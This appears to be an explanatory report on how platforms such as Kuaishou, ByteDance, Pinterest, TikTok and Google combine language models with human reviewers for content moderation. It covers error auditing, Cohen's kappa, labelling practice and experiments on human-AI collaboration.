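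For the daily update, Kuaishou adds a queue of the day's most popular videos, where a missed violation would reach the most people. The system provisionally treats popular and well-liked videos as acceptable and the others as violations. It then selects videos where the current model gives the opposite answer, and human reviewers decide whether they break the rules. If the model was wrong, a method called direct preference optimisation trains it to prefer the corrected answer to its own. If the model was right and viewers simply disliked the video, the training example explains why the content may upset people without breaking the rules. A few hundred such cases are enough for an update.

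In this design, reports influence which cases reviewers look at, but the reviewers decide the label. This gives some protection against organised groups that report videos they disagree with, though such a group could still fill the queue with its targets and take up reviewers' time.

KuaiMod correctly classified 92.4% of the 1,000 videos in an offline test, compared with 82.3% for the best competing model trained on the same data. However, the test contained few contested cases, because the violations had drawn strong negative reactions, the acceptable videos had drawn almost none, and the researchers kept only videos on which annotators agreed. The models could also use viewers' comments, which don't exist when a video is first uploaded.

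The live test covered two Kuaishou services, each with more than 10 million daily users. KuaiMod examined only videos with more than five reports and stopped the platform from promoting those it judged to be violations. The rate of user reports fell by 24.34% on one service and 18.98% on the other, while the number of daily users and the time they spent hardly changed.

This shows that users saw fewer videos they wanted to report, but not that KuaiMod's decisions were correct. A crude rule that stopped promoting any video with more than five reports would also have lowered the report rate, probably by more. It would have suppressed unpopular but acceptable videos too, and the report rate would not reflect this. Lu and colleagues would need to audit the suppressed videos to show how many broke the rules, but they report no precision figure for the live system.

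### One caption for many tasks at ByteDance

UNIVID writes a caption of up to 150 words for each video, noting details that matter under ByteDance's policy, such as three men riding on one motorcycle. The first stage of the pipeline combines this analysis with the title and on-screen text to find risky videos, and another component uses it to find similar past violations. UNIVID also generates keywords that the advertising system uses to target ads. A human reviewer can compare a caption with the video, which is easier than interpreting a bare score.

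On ByteDance's test of 17,210 videos, UNIVID's captions included only 54.3% of the details that made a video a violation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's captions included 55.1% and GPT-4.1's 36.1%, partly because GPT-4.1 sometimes refused to describe harmful content. The model that makes the final decision also receives the video frames, transcript and profile text so that it can detect details the caption omits.

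Yang and colleagues report that the new system reduced missed violations by 42.7% and false removals by 37.0%. The rate of missed violations, weighted by views, fell from 0.255% to 0.146%. If this rate is a share of all views, missed violations still received about 15 of every 10,000 views, down from about 26.

False removals fell from 35.4% to 22.3%, apparently as a share of enforcement actions. This reading fits the final decision stage's precision of 78.3%, which means 21.7% of its actions were wrong. The system is in production, but all these figures come from simulated evaluations.

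In the same simulations, adding the component that retrieves past violations raised the share of videos the system acted on from 1.34% to 1.48% but lowered precision from 85.4% to 78.3%. If these figures describe the same traffic, retrieval added about 1,400 actions per million videos, of which only about 150 were correct. Removing 1,250 acceptable videos to catch 150 violations would be hard to justify except for very serious harm, so the extra cases would be better candidates for escalation than for automatic removal.

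UNIVID also samples a limited number of frames, so it can miss a violation that appears in only one. Most pipelines can similarly miss violations in the audio, because they transcribe speech and discard everything else. Ye and colleagues trained a TikTok model to process the audio directly, and measured its precision averaged over all levels of recall. For sexual content, where random guessing would score about 0.12, using audio with a fully retrained model raised the score from 0.447 to 0.554. For violent content, the score rose only from 0.559 to 0.580, a difference that may be due to chance.

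More accurate transcription didn't guarantee better moderation. Ye and colleagues trained two versions of the model with the same amount of computing. One version focused on transcribing speech and made fewer errors in a multilingual test (20.3% against 29.9%). The other had more training on questions about what sounds mean and was better at detecting sexual content, scoring 0.565 against 0.459.

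### Pinterest's system for the grey zone

*PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest decides which uncertain posts people need to review. The system, PinSieve, looks for one kind of low-quality content, which the paper doesn't name. This content doesn't necessarily break Pinterest's policy, so a post the system misses may not be a violation. But the work has to be divided between AI and people just as it does when looking for violations, and the paper explains this division in unusual detail.

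Smaller models and rules first settle the easy posts. PinSieve handles the rest, called the grey zone in the paper. Its 2-billion-parameter vision-language model examines the image and its text and computes a score from the raw values for "yes" and "no", as TikTok's ranker does. Posts that score below a threshold pass automatically, and the rest go to human reviewers. The model can't remove anything, so a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't directly affect the user.

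Pinterest sets the threshold to meet a target miss rate, the share of low-quality posts that pass without review, so it doesn't need to assign an explicit weight to each error.

The company first ran PinSieve alongside the old system for three weeks without letting it affect decisions. After the switch, the share of grey-zone posts that passed automatically rose from 20.48% to 41.99%. For the same number of grey-zone posts, reviewers would therefore receive 27% fewer. Reviewer productivity rose by 25.7% and operating costs fell by 16.2%. Decisions also arrived on the same day instead of the next, which matters because new posts get much of their attention early.

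An estimated 13.18% of low-quality posts in the grey zone passed without review, a slightly lower share than before. If the system had passed 42% of posts at random, it would have missed about 42% of the low-quality ones. The estimate doesn't include low-quality posts that the smaller models had already let through.

The live results were worse than the offline results for the same training method. Offline, with a threshold chosen to keep the miss rate below 10%, the model passed 46.90% of posts and missed 8.71% of the low-quality ones. In production, it passed fewer posts and missed a larger share of the low-quality ones. Differences in the data may explain this, but a platform that planned its staffing from the offline results would have planned for too few reviewers.

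Most of the offline gain came from ordinary training on 200,000 examples, which raised the automatic pass rate from 10.77% to 38.85% and left the miss rate almost unchanged. Training on a larger model's answers and explanations added most of the rest. Those explanations can be wrong, so another model checks them. It rated 92.2% of a sample as faithful to the evidence. Of the others, 44.4% seemed to come from mistakes in the human labels, which suggests roughly 3.5% of the sampled posts had the wrong label.

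### Auditing posts that nobody reviews

To estimate its miss rate, Pinterest has reviewers check a sample of the posts that pass automatically. The system records each post's probability of entering the sample and weights the post by the inverse of that probability. A post with a 1% chance gets a weight of 100 because it represents about 100 similar posts. Escalated posts normally all get a label, so each has a weight of 1.

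In this hypothetical example, 40,000 posts pass automatically, and Pinterest audits the riskier ones more heavily.

| Posts that passed | Number | Audit probability | Audited | Low-quality posts found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 30,000 | 1% | 300 | 3 | 300 |
| Scores near the threshold | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |

If reviewers also find 5,200 low-quality posts among the escalated ones, the estimated miss rate is 800 divided by 6,000, or 13.3%. Counting the labels without weighting them would give 53 divided by 5,253, or 1.0%. A platform that doesn't record audit probabilities could easily believe its model is far better than it is.

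The estimate is still uncertain, because one more low-quality post in the first row would add 100 to the estimated total. Gao and colleagues limit extreme weights so that a few posts don't dominate the result, but this can understate the miss rate if the missed posts are the heavily weighted ones.

Another component of the audit sorts the posts the model missed by cause, such as badly calibrated scores, misread images or ambiguous policy, so that staff can tell whether to improve the model or clarify the policy.

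### Updating the model without making it worse

A model needs regular retraining as content changes, but most of its new labels come from posts it escalated. Gao and colleagues used six months of past data to test ways to handle this missing-label problem. Each month, they selected 50,000 stored examples, retrained the model on them (a method called replay) and tested it on the following month's posts. The table shows the average share of low-quality posts that the model would miss if it automatically passed the lowest-scoring 30%, 40% or 50% of posts.

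| Monthly update | 30% passed | 40% passed | 50% passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.00% | 17.06% | 21.69% |
| Representative random sample | 8.59% | 13.03% | 17.73% |
| Controlled mixture | 5.95% | 9.54% | 13.29% |

The controlled mixture combines representative, recent and uncertain examples. Software accepts a batch only if its share of low-quality posts is close to the natural share and its distribution of scores resembles that of live traffic. If the batch differs too much, the software replaces some of its examples with representative ones.

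These limits matter because focusing on the model's mistakes can make it perform worse than chance. In a test on the final month, Gao and colleagues retrained a model mainly on examples it had got wrong. When half of the posts passed automatically, it missed 71.92% of the low-quality ones, whereas passing half at random would have missed about 50%. The model had learned from a distorted set of examples that included few of the decisions it usually got right.

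Gao and colleagues measured the improvement from 17.73% to 13.29% offline, not in the live system. They acknowledge that fixed rules can be hard to beat when a platform updates a model for only one kind of content, so the result doesn't show that a language model needs to manage the process. A new version has to pass tests on later data and run without affecting decisions before Pinterest can deploy it.

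### Finding problems that the policy doesn't cover

All of these systems look for problems that someone has already defined. *When Rules Fall Short* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a TikTok agent that searches for new ones. For example, TikTok's clickbait rules didn't mention stickers with the tag "#teamwork" that encourage people to like or follow an account. Another gap involved AI-generated videos in which food turns into human-like figures and someone eats it.

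The agent first considers whether a video conflicts with the purpose of a rule, even if the wording doesn't cover it. For clickbait, this includes considering whether people are likely to engage out of genuine interest or because the video has manipulated them. The agent then excludes videos that existing rules cover, using TikTok's current classifier when it is unsure. Next, it sorts the rest into variants of known problems and new groups. Finally, it drafts new or revised definitions with examples, which people review.

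The review is necessary because the agent makes many mistakes. Its best F1, averaged over the four possible outcomes, was 0.63 for clickbait and 0.59 for disturbing content. Fine-tuned models scored only 0.37 on both. In two cases, the agent mistook a harmless video for a manipulative cliffhanger because it contained the words "Part 2". A draft policy based on such misclassified videos could cause false removals across the platform.

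Yu and colleagues report that the average time from finding a suspicious video to updating the policy fell from 25.8 days to 7.7. Human review takes 7.0 of those 7.7 days, so a faster agent would save little more time. The 7.7 days don't include the time annotators then need to label videos under the new policy, or the time engineers need to train a classifier on those labels.

In the live test, classifiers trained under the old and new clickbait policies received the same amount of traffic. The share of views that went to videos with the newly defined problems fell from 0.0047% to about 0.0040%, a relative reduction of 14.9%, or seven fewer views per million. The old classifier went live on April 6, 2025, and the new one on April 18, so some of the difference could come from changes in what people were posting.

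Once people have identified a dangerous trend, ByteDance can train a small detector for it on UNIVID's stored analysis with fewer than 50 examples. In a simulation on dangerous behaviour in schools, using this analysis raised recall from 56.7% to 86.7%, with precision held at 65%. About a third of the detector's flags would still be wrong, so it could give reviewers an early warning while the company develops a better classifier, but it would be a poor basis for automatic removals.

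### How far to trust the companies' results

The main strength of these papers is that they deal with real traffic, which a fixed test set can't reproduce. The Pinterest paper is especially useful because it separates live results from offline ones and explains how it estimates errors on posts that nobody normally reviews.

However, most of the researchers work for the companies whose systems they evaluate. They choose which results to publish, and a company has little reason to write about a system that failed. Outsiders usually can't repeat the tests. ByteDance withholds UNIVID's code, model and training data to make evasion harder. The concern is reasonable, but withholding them also prevents independent checks. Kuaishou has released its 1,000-video test set, but not the live data behind the fall in reports.

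Undisclosed policies make the results harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues number their 12 kinds of violation without naming them, and Ye and colleagues reveal only that their two categories concern sexual and violent content. A 41% rise in enforcement could mean that TikTok found many more dangerous videos or that it restricted many more borderline ones. Readers can't weigh the benefits against the false removals without knowing which rules the system applied.

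A single figure for false removals, like the one for UNIVID, also can't show whether errors affect some groups of users more than others. Chen and colleagues tested their agent on sexually suggestive videos in the five largest language groups, and F1 ranged from 72.4% to 79.1%. In the group with the worst results, the agent wrongly flagged 13.2% of acceptable videos, compared with 8.6% overall. They think a wider check is needed before TikTok accepts more of the agent's labels without human review.

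Independent researchers can avoid some of these problems if they can sample posts themselves. Majumdar and colleagues did this on Bluesky and found that harmful posts can go undetected even though the platform uses both software and human moderators. They could publish this finding whether or not it reflected well on the company. But only the platform can test a new system on live traffic or measure how it changes reviewers' work.

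The companies measure reviewers' work narrowly. Pinterest reports that its reviewers became more productive, but it treats their decisions as correct when calculating the miss rate. When software handles the easier posts, reviewers are left with a harder mix and may make more mistakes. The productivity figure would not reveal those mistakes, so Pinterest would also have to check the reviewers' decisions against a reference set.

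## How human trainers and quality-assurance teams supervise the models

A platform needs cases with agreed answers to check its reviewers or models, and people have to work out those answers one case at a time. This work also produces the labels and policy changes that improve the models.

### From one contested video to a better model

The video described earlier, in which a cook pours wine into a sauce and praises the brand, is a contested case on a platform that bans videos promoting alcohol.

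Three trainers label the video separately, without seeing the model's answer or each other's. Two would remove it and one would allow it. If they had talked first, the third might have given way, and nobody would have learned that the rule was unclear. Each trainer writes a reason. The two who would remove the video cite its praise for the brand, while the third writes that nobody drinks or suggests drinking. These reasons show that all three saw the same facts but read the word "promote" differently.

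A policy expert then makes a ruling. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy with the experts who write the policy at the top. Below them are specialists who label reference cases, then lead reviewers, and finally the ordinary reviewers and models that handle most of the volume. The expert might allow the cooking video because praising an ingredient counts as promotion only if the speaker encourages people to drink it.

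The platform should edit the policy if the wording doesn't answer the question and similar videos are likely to follow. An edit reaches reviewers and models at the same time. But a model's decisions are sensitive to wording, as Lu and colleagues note, so the platform should retest the model on the whole reference set after each edit.

If the rule is clear but the model misapplies it, an example in the prompt may be enough. Staff can add or remove one in minutes, though each example makes every call to the model slightly more expensive. *Promptimizer* (2025) describes a tool that helps creators correct their own comment filters in a similar way. When a user corrects a mistake, the tool suggests possible reasons for the correction. The user picks or edits one, and the tool then drafts several revised prompts to choose from.

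Fine-tuning makes sense when a model repeats the same mistake across many posts. A single video will hardly change a model, so trainers need more examples like it. *Audio-Enhanced Vision-Language Modeling with Latent Space Broadening for High Quality Data Expansion* (2025) describes a method that searches for the nearest neighbours of known bad cases in the model's internal representation of the content. People should still check the labels of these neighbours, because a small difference, such as a cook raising a glass to the camera, could reverse the correct label.

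The video belongs in the reference set if the ruling is firm and the set has few similar cases. The video and any near copies must then stay out of the prompt and the training data. Otherwise, a good score may only show that the model was given the answer.

### OpenAI's policy loop of 2023 and later practice

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) made a version of this process widely known. Policy experts wrote a guideline and labelled a small set of examples. GPT-4 read the guideline and labelled the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differed, the experts asked GPT-4 for its reasoning, looked for ambiguity in the policy and clarified the text. They repeated the cycle until they were satisfied. OpenAI said this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours, and that it could then use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model for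 moderation at scale.

Search Engine Journal described an OpenAI example in which a person labelled a text K3, for promoting non-violent harm, but GPT-4 classified it as not violating the policy on illicit behaviour. GPT-4's explanation helped the reviewer find the unclear part of the policy. Such a disagreement doesn't show which label is right, because the policy may be vague, the model may have misapplied it, or the expert may have relied on an unwritten rule that other reviewers don't know.

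If experts keep rewriting a policy until GPT-4 gives the right answers on a small set of examples, the final score on those examples will overstate how well the policy works on other content. They need to test the new wording on fresh cases.

Earlier, GPT-4 had performed about as well as lightly trained moderators and worse than well-trained ones in every area tested, according to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*. By October 2025, OpenAI was using Safety Reasoner, whose policy the company could revise in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with a stricter policy and adjusts it as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all computing.

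Platforms have also made the loop more formal. Pinterest ties every label to a fixed version of the policy. When the policy changes, specialists relabel the reference set so that staff can see which posts have switched between allowed and violating before reviewers or models apply the new rules. Engineers also set a target before they revise a prompt, such as beating a non-expert reviewer by 5% on a chosen measure. They then know when to stop, although repeated testing on the same set can still fit the prompt to the quirks of that set.

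### Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers can agree often simply because most posts are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each allows a post. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

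Suppose two reviewers each allow 90% of posts and make the same decision on 90%. If their decisions were independent, both would allow 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of posts and both would remove 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so *p*ₑ, the agreement expected by chance, is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only about 0.44.

| Of 100 posts | Second reviewer allows | Second reviewer removes |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer allows | 85 | 5 |
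| First reviewer removes | 5 | 5 |

The reviewers in the table agree on 90% of posts, but they agree much less on which posts to remove. Each would remove ten, and only five of those are the same. If both had removed half of all posts and still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Kappa values from sets with different shares of violations are therefore hard to compare.

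Reviewers can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Pinterest measures agreement between reviewers with a statistic called kappa and separately compares their answers with the reference set. A low kappa suggests that the policy is ambiguous or the training has failed. If kappa is high but many answers are wrong, the reviewers probably share a misunderstanding, and the platform needs to retrain them on that point.

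### Google's confusing pairs

Experts' time is scarce, so it matters which posts they label. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google chooses ads for experts to label. A language model first labels a large set of ads, for example as clickbait or benign. Software then groups similar ads within each label. Where a clickbait group overlaps a benign one, the model may not be distinguishing the two reliably, so the software picks pairs of very similar ads with different labels.

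One such pair might be "The flight trick airlines hate" and "Five ways to find cheaper flights". Experts label both. If they call both clickbait, or neither, the model's boundary between clickbait and other content is in the wrong place. When there are too many pairs to label, the software prioritises those that cover more of the range of content.

Google randomly splits the experts' labels into one set for fine-tuning the model and another for testing it. The fine-tuned model then labels ads again, and the process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

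The experiments used two small Gemini models and two tasks, one harder than the other. For comparison, Google also trained each model on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. The table gives kappa values, which for the models measure agreement with the experts.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowdworkers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
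| 3.25-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model's agreement with experts rose by 55% to 65% after fine-tuning on about 400 examples for the easier task and 250 for the harder one. The smaller model barely improved, though it matched its earlier scores with far less data. It may have been too small to learn the distinctions the experts were making.

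Even the larger model scored well below the experts. If the model and the experts each labeled 40% of the ads as violating, roughly the share in these sets, kappas of 0.36, 0.56 and 0.81 mean agreement on about 69%, 79% and 91% of ads. These ads were chosen because they were confusing, so agreement on ordinary ads should be higher.

The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no scores. In the experiments, the training data shrank by a factor of about 250 to 400.

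It is also unclear how much of the gain came from choosing pairs, because the new data had better labels and a higher share of violations (about 40%, compared with about 5% in the crowdworkers' data). A fairer test of the selection method would have included a few hundred randomly chosen ads labelled by the same experts.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with four ways of choosing the most informative comments on German political parties' TikTok accounts. None of the four was reliably better than random selection. But a model had already narrowed about 278,000 comments to 26,000 about immigration, so the pool was full of relevant examples. Choosing carefully probably matters more for ordinary ad traffic, where less than 1% of ads are clickbait.

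### Training labels written by models

The German study also tested whether people need to write training labels. Crowdworkers labelled 3,800 comments for hostility towards immigrants, with one person per comment, for $316. GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool of 26,000 comments for $28. The researchers then trained four small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the majority view of at least three people. Three of the four did better with GPT-5.2's labels. The biggest gain in F1, averaged over the two classes, was from 0.726 to 0.771. The fourth classifier's score fell from 0.740 to 0.718.

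This worked even though people who labelled some of the same comments confirmed only 61% of those GPT-5.2 had marked as hostile. A classifier can learn from many imperfect labels if the mistakes partly cancel out, but a wrong label in the reference set directly distorts the score.

Mistakes that all point in the same direction don't cancel out. Kath and colleagues cite Zhang (2025), who found that some older models consistently labeled too little content as abusive and others too much, whatever the dataset or prompt. In the German study, every model flagged far too many comments about border control. GPT-5.2 marked these comments as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did.

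The form of the question also affected the labels. In a pilot with a single overall question, agreement between people (kappa) was only 0.175. The researchers then asked separately whether the comment was about immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement in the later rounds was 0.43 to 0.49, although on a slightly different measure. Asking GPT-5.2 the same two questions cut its excess of hostile labels on welfare and economic competition from 28.7 percentage points to 0.7. The excess on border control did not fall, so someone still has to check the results for each topic.

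Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Depending on the classifier, 2% to 14% of errors had a confidence above 90% with human labels, compared with 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels. A platform that escalates cases below 90% confidence would tend to miss a larger share of errors with model labels, even if there were fewer errors in total. It should set its escalation threshold again after changing the source of its labels.

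Explanations written by models can also be poor training data. Kath and colleagues describe research by Meguellati (2025) in which models often cleaned up toxic language when explaining it, leaving out the words a classifier needed to learn.

### How quality audits work

A reference set tests whether a reviewer or model can apply the policy. Some operations mix cases from the set into normal work to monitor accuracy continuously, as Educative describes. This works only if reviewers can't recognise the test cases.

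Pinterest's reference set is meant to cover as many kinds of content as possible. Software sorts images into 256 broad groups and counts how many of those groups appear in the set. Another model estimates how similar each new candidate is to what is already in the set, and specialists label the least similar ones first. Pinterest deliberately includes many rare and difficult posts, so error rates on the set will be higher than in daily work.

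Platforms also have to decide how many people should label each case. With 3,000 labels, a platform could label 3,000 posts once each or 300 posts ten times each. The first option covers more kinds of content, and the second gives a much better picture of where people disagree. Korn and Welty (2026) studied this trade-off at Google in *Building better AI benchmarks*. According to The Decoder, they used a simulator based on five real datasets to find which split reliably shows that one model is worse than another.

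Adding reviewers doesn't always improve accuracy much. Tian and colleagues compared single reviewers, majority votes of three reviewers and several models on adult content, but published only the differences from a single reviewer's scores. Those differences imply that one non-expert reviewer caught about 75% of violations and wrongly flagged about 13% of allowed posts. A majority of three such reviewers caught only about 79% of violations, compared with about 84% if their mistakes had been independent, which suggests that reviewers tend to miss the same posts. An expert can correct a misreading they share, which adding another non-expert vote would not do.

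The same calculation shows that a model and a person with similar accuracy can make very different mistakes. With one prompt, GPT-5 (no longer a current model) was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the single reviewer, but it caught about 89% of violations and wrongly flagged about 30% of allowed posts. The extra false alarms would matter much more on live traffic, where violations are rarer.

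In a blind second review, another person judges a post without seeing the first decision, so that it can't sway them. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert blindly relabel 120 comments that a crowd had already labeled. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of the comments (kappa = 0.73), and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous.

Calibration meetings deal with the disagreements that such checks reveal. Reviewers first label the same posts alone, then compare their reasons with a policy expert. The platform should measure kappa from the labels they gave before the meeting, since agreement afterwards may show only that they heard the same answer. It can then have reviewers label new posts to see whether they have learned the rule.

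Models can help choose which human decisions to audit. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* describes a model that predicts annotators' mistakes from features of the task and how they worked on it. In a programme for rating search results, it ranked a wrong label as riskier than a right one 65% to 75% of the time. That is accurate enough to help an audit find more mistakes, but not to establish that a particular decision is wrong. A manager who took the error rate in such an audit as the reviewers' normal rate would judge them too harshly, because the model selects decisions that are more likely to be wrong.

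Pinterest used to measure prevalence by the majority vote of three people. It now uses a language model, which made labelling more than 30 times cheaper and ten times faster. Staff regularly test the model on the newest reference cases, and a falling score suggests that content has changed in ways the model doesn't handle well. They also regularly repeat an old test with the same cases, model and prompt. If that score changes, the likely cause is a software fault or randomness in how the model runs.

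### What three missed violations in 3,000 posts can show

None of these checks replaces a random sample of automated decisions. Suppose the hypothetical platform with 10 million posts a day audits 3,000 of the posts its model didn't flag and finds three violations. The estimated miss rate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02% to 0.29%. The platform would find three or more violations in only about one in 40 such audits if the true rate were at the bottom of that range, and three or fewer about as rarely if it were at the top.

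With 9.86 million unflagged posts a day, the interval runs from about 2,000 to about 29,000 missed violations a day. The model may not have changed even if next month's audit finds six violations instead of three. Larger samples narrow the interval slowly.

| Posts audited | Violations found | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 12,000 | 12 | 0.05% to 0.17% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 0.07% to 0.14% |

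The largest of these audits would cost about $19,500 at the 65 cents per video that Zefr paid for professional review. Pinterest audits risky posts more heavily and weights the results, which gives a more precise estimate for the same money.

Results for smaller groups are even less certain. If the 3,000 posts are spread evenly over ten languages, each language has 300. Even if none of those 300 posts contains a violation, the miss rate for that language could still be about 1%, ten times the overall estimate. To measure how well its model works in Urdu, a platform needs a separate, larger sample of Urdu posts.

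The confidence interval is also reliable only if the auditors label posts correctly. If they wrongly mark one allowed post in 1,000 as a violation, they will report about three violations in 3,000 posts even when the model has missed none. An expert should therefore check every violation they report. Auditors also overlook violations, which would make the estimated miss rate too low, so the expert should relabel some of the posts they passed.

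### When the model shapes the labels that test it

Building a reference set by having reviewers check a model's answers may cost less than labelling posts from scratch, but it can make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 posts, and reviewers who see its answers accept half of its mistakes. The set will contain 100 wrong labels, and the model will appear to be right 90% of the time instead of 80%. If the platform also trains on those labels, the next model will learn the 100 mistakes as correct answers.

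Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, workers assigned themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or advice from family, to 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided and others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama.

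GPT-4's answers had an average F1 of 0.47 when measured against the majority view of people working alone, and the same answers scored 0.79 when measured against people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The suggestions also changed the apparent findings. People found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in four quotes when they worked alone and in 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions.

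The suggestions did not save time either. People spent 54 seconds on each quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They did feel more confident with suggestions. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without help and on 38% when the interface had already highlighted them. A quality team that looked only at agreement would have concluded that the labels had improved.

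F1 rose because the labels used to score the model had changed, so the increase wasn't evidence that the model had improved. The experiment doesn't prove that the new labels were worse, since the themes were open to interpretation and no expert decided which labels were correct. It also used crowdworkers, and trained moderators may defer to a model to a different degree.

The most direct remedy is for people to label reference cases before they see any model's answer. They can use a model's suggestions when labeling training data, where some mistakes do less harm, as long as the platform has a random sample of that data labeled without suggestions to measure their effect. Each label needs a record of who or what produced it, which Pinterest's PinSieve keeps for the examples it reuses in training. Without this record, staff can't later separate independent labels from those that a model influenced.

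Taking suggestions from a different company's model is a weaker safeguard. In the New York data, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62, much more closely than either model's labels matched those of unaided people, so a reference set influenced by one model would probably overstate the other's accuracy too.

Blind labelling doesn't help if the model's output determines which posts enter the test. Google kept its fine-tuning and test labels separate, but both came from pairs that had confused earlier versions of the model. Hakimi and colleagues drew their test set from a sample enriched using GPT-5.2's labels. In both cases, posts that the model misclassified with high confidence may be missing from the test. Part of every reference set should therefore come from posts chosen at random, with no model involved.

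## Controlled experiments with reviewers who work alongside AI

Seeing an AI's suggestion can change a reviewer's decision on a live case as easily as it can change a label in a reference set. Whether reviewers improve on the model's decisions therefore depends on which cases they receive and what they see on the screen. Few published experiments involve professional moderators, so much of the evidence comes from crowdworkers, ordinary users and people doing other kinds of work.

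### Google's pilots of 2024

An early study from Google, by Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, sets out five ways for a language model to work with reviewers:

- The model filters out posts that are clearly allowed, and reviewers see the rest.
- The model acts at once on clear violations, or moves them to the front of the queue.
- The model decides every case in a queue, and appeals go elsewhere.
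- The model and a reviewer judge the same post, and more reviewers look at it if they disagree.
- The model helps a reviewer to understand a post, for example by highlighting words that may break a rule.

Google piloted the first and the last with PaLM 2, a model now long out of date. The queue held English-language user reports under more than 20 policies, and about 90% of the reports were wrong. In the first pilot, the model and the reviewers both judged 2,700 items over 30 days, but the model's answers had no effect on enforcement. Set to keep 95.1% of violations, the filter would have removed 415 of every 1,000 reports from the review queue, including about five real violations.

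In the second pilot, reviewers who had volunteered worked for two weeks with the model's keywords highlighted in each text. Their recall was 9 percentage points higher than in the previous two weeks and their precision 11 points higher, with no significant change in speed. There was no control group, so practice or a change in the content could explain some of the gain. Each period covered a little over 500 items. If only 10% were violations, as in the whole queue, a 9-point change in recall would amount to about five posts and could easily be chance. Thomas and colleagues report high statistical significance, so the sample may have contained more violations than usual.

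### Letting people choose where the model may act

In conditional delegation, people describe the posts on which they trust the model, and this description replaces the confidence threshold. Lai, Carton and colleagues tested this with 240 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022).

Each worker searched a large set of comments and chose at least ten keywords. The system would report a comment only if it contained one of the keywords and the model also judged it toxic. A comparison group wrote manual rules that reported every comment containing a keyword, much as volunteer moderators on Reddit do with a tool called AutoModerator. Half of the workers had Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and half had Reddit comments, which did not.

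On both sites, the workers' rules gave higher precision than the model alone. On Wikipedia, they were also more precise than the manual rules. One of the most productive keywords there was "you", which would be useless as a manual rule but worked because the model could tell a personal attack from an ordinary use of the word. On Reddit, combining rules with the model had no advantage over manual rules because the model was much weaker there. Some workers saw a list of the words that most influenced the model. On Reddit, their rules had lower precision than the manual ones, probably because the list led them to choose a swear word that Reddit users often write in harmless comments.

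The experiment measured precision and the number of correct reports but not recall, and the rules did not cover abuse that contained none of the keywords. The approach is still relevant because platforms make similar choices on a larger scale. TikTok, for example, relies on automatic removal mainly in clear-cut areas such as nudity. The Reddit result suggests that people can't fully make up for a model that doesn't suit the content.

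### Whether people improve on a stronger model

Two newer experiments tested dividing work between people and AI based on confidence, though neither used moderation tasks. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people and a model check 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. The model searched the web and answered each question 50 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed.

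The model was correct on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of crowdworkers on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the crowd was correct 71.3% of the time and the model only 60.5%. Using the crowd's answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This removed about 30 errors and took around 1,500 ratings, or about 50 per error. The measured gain may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences.

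In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), passing questions to people based on an AI model's confidence hardly helped. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini answered questions on subjects that included science, long documents and spotting deception. The model alone scored 68.9%, and passing some questions to people raised this to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so passing exactly those questions to people could have added almost nine points. The system found few of them because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

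The questions the model was least confident about were also too hard for most people. Unaided participants answered 28.4% of them correctly, compared with 37.7% for the model, so escalating them to unaided people would have made the results worse. When participants saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their score rose to 38.3%, an advantage over the model of less than one question out of 122. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, they did not improve significantly.

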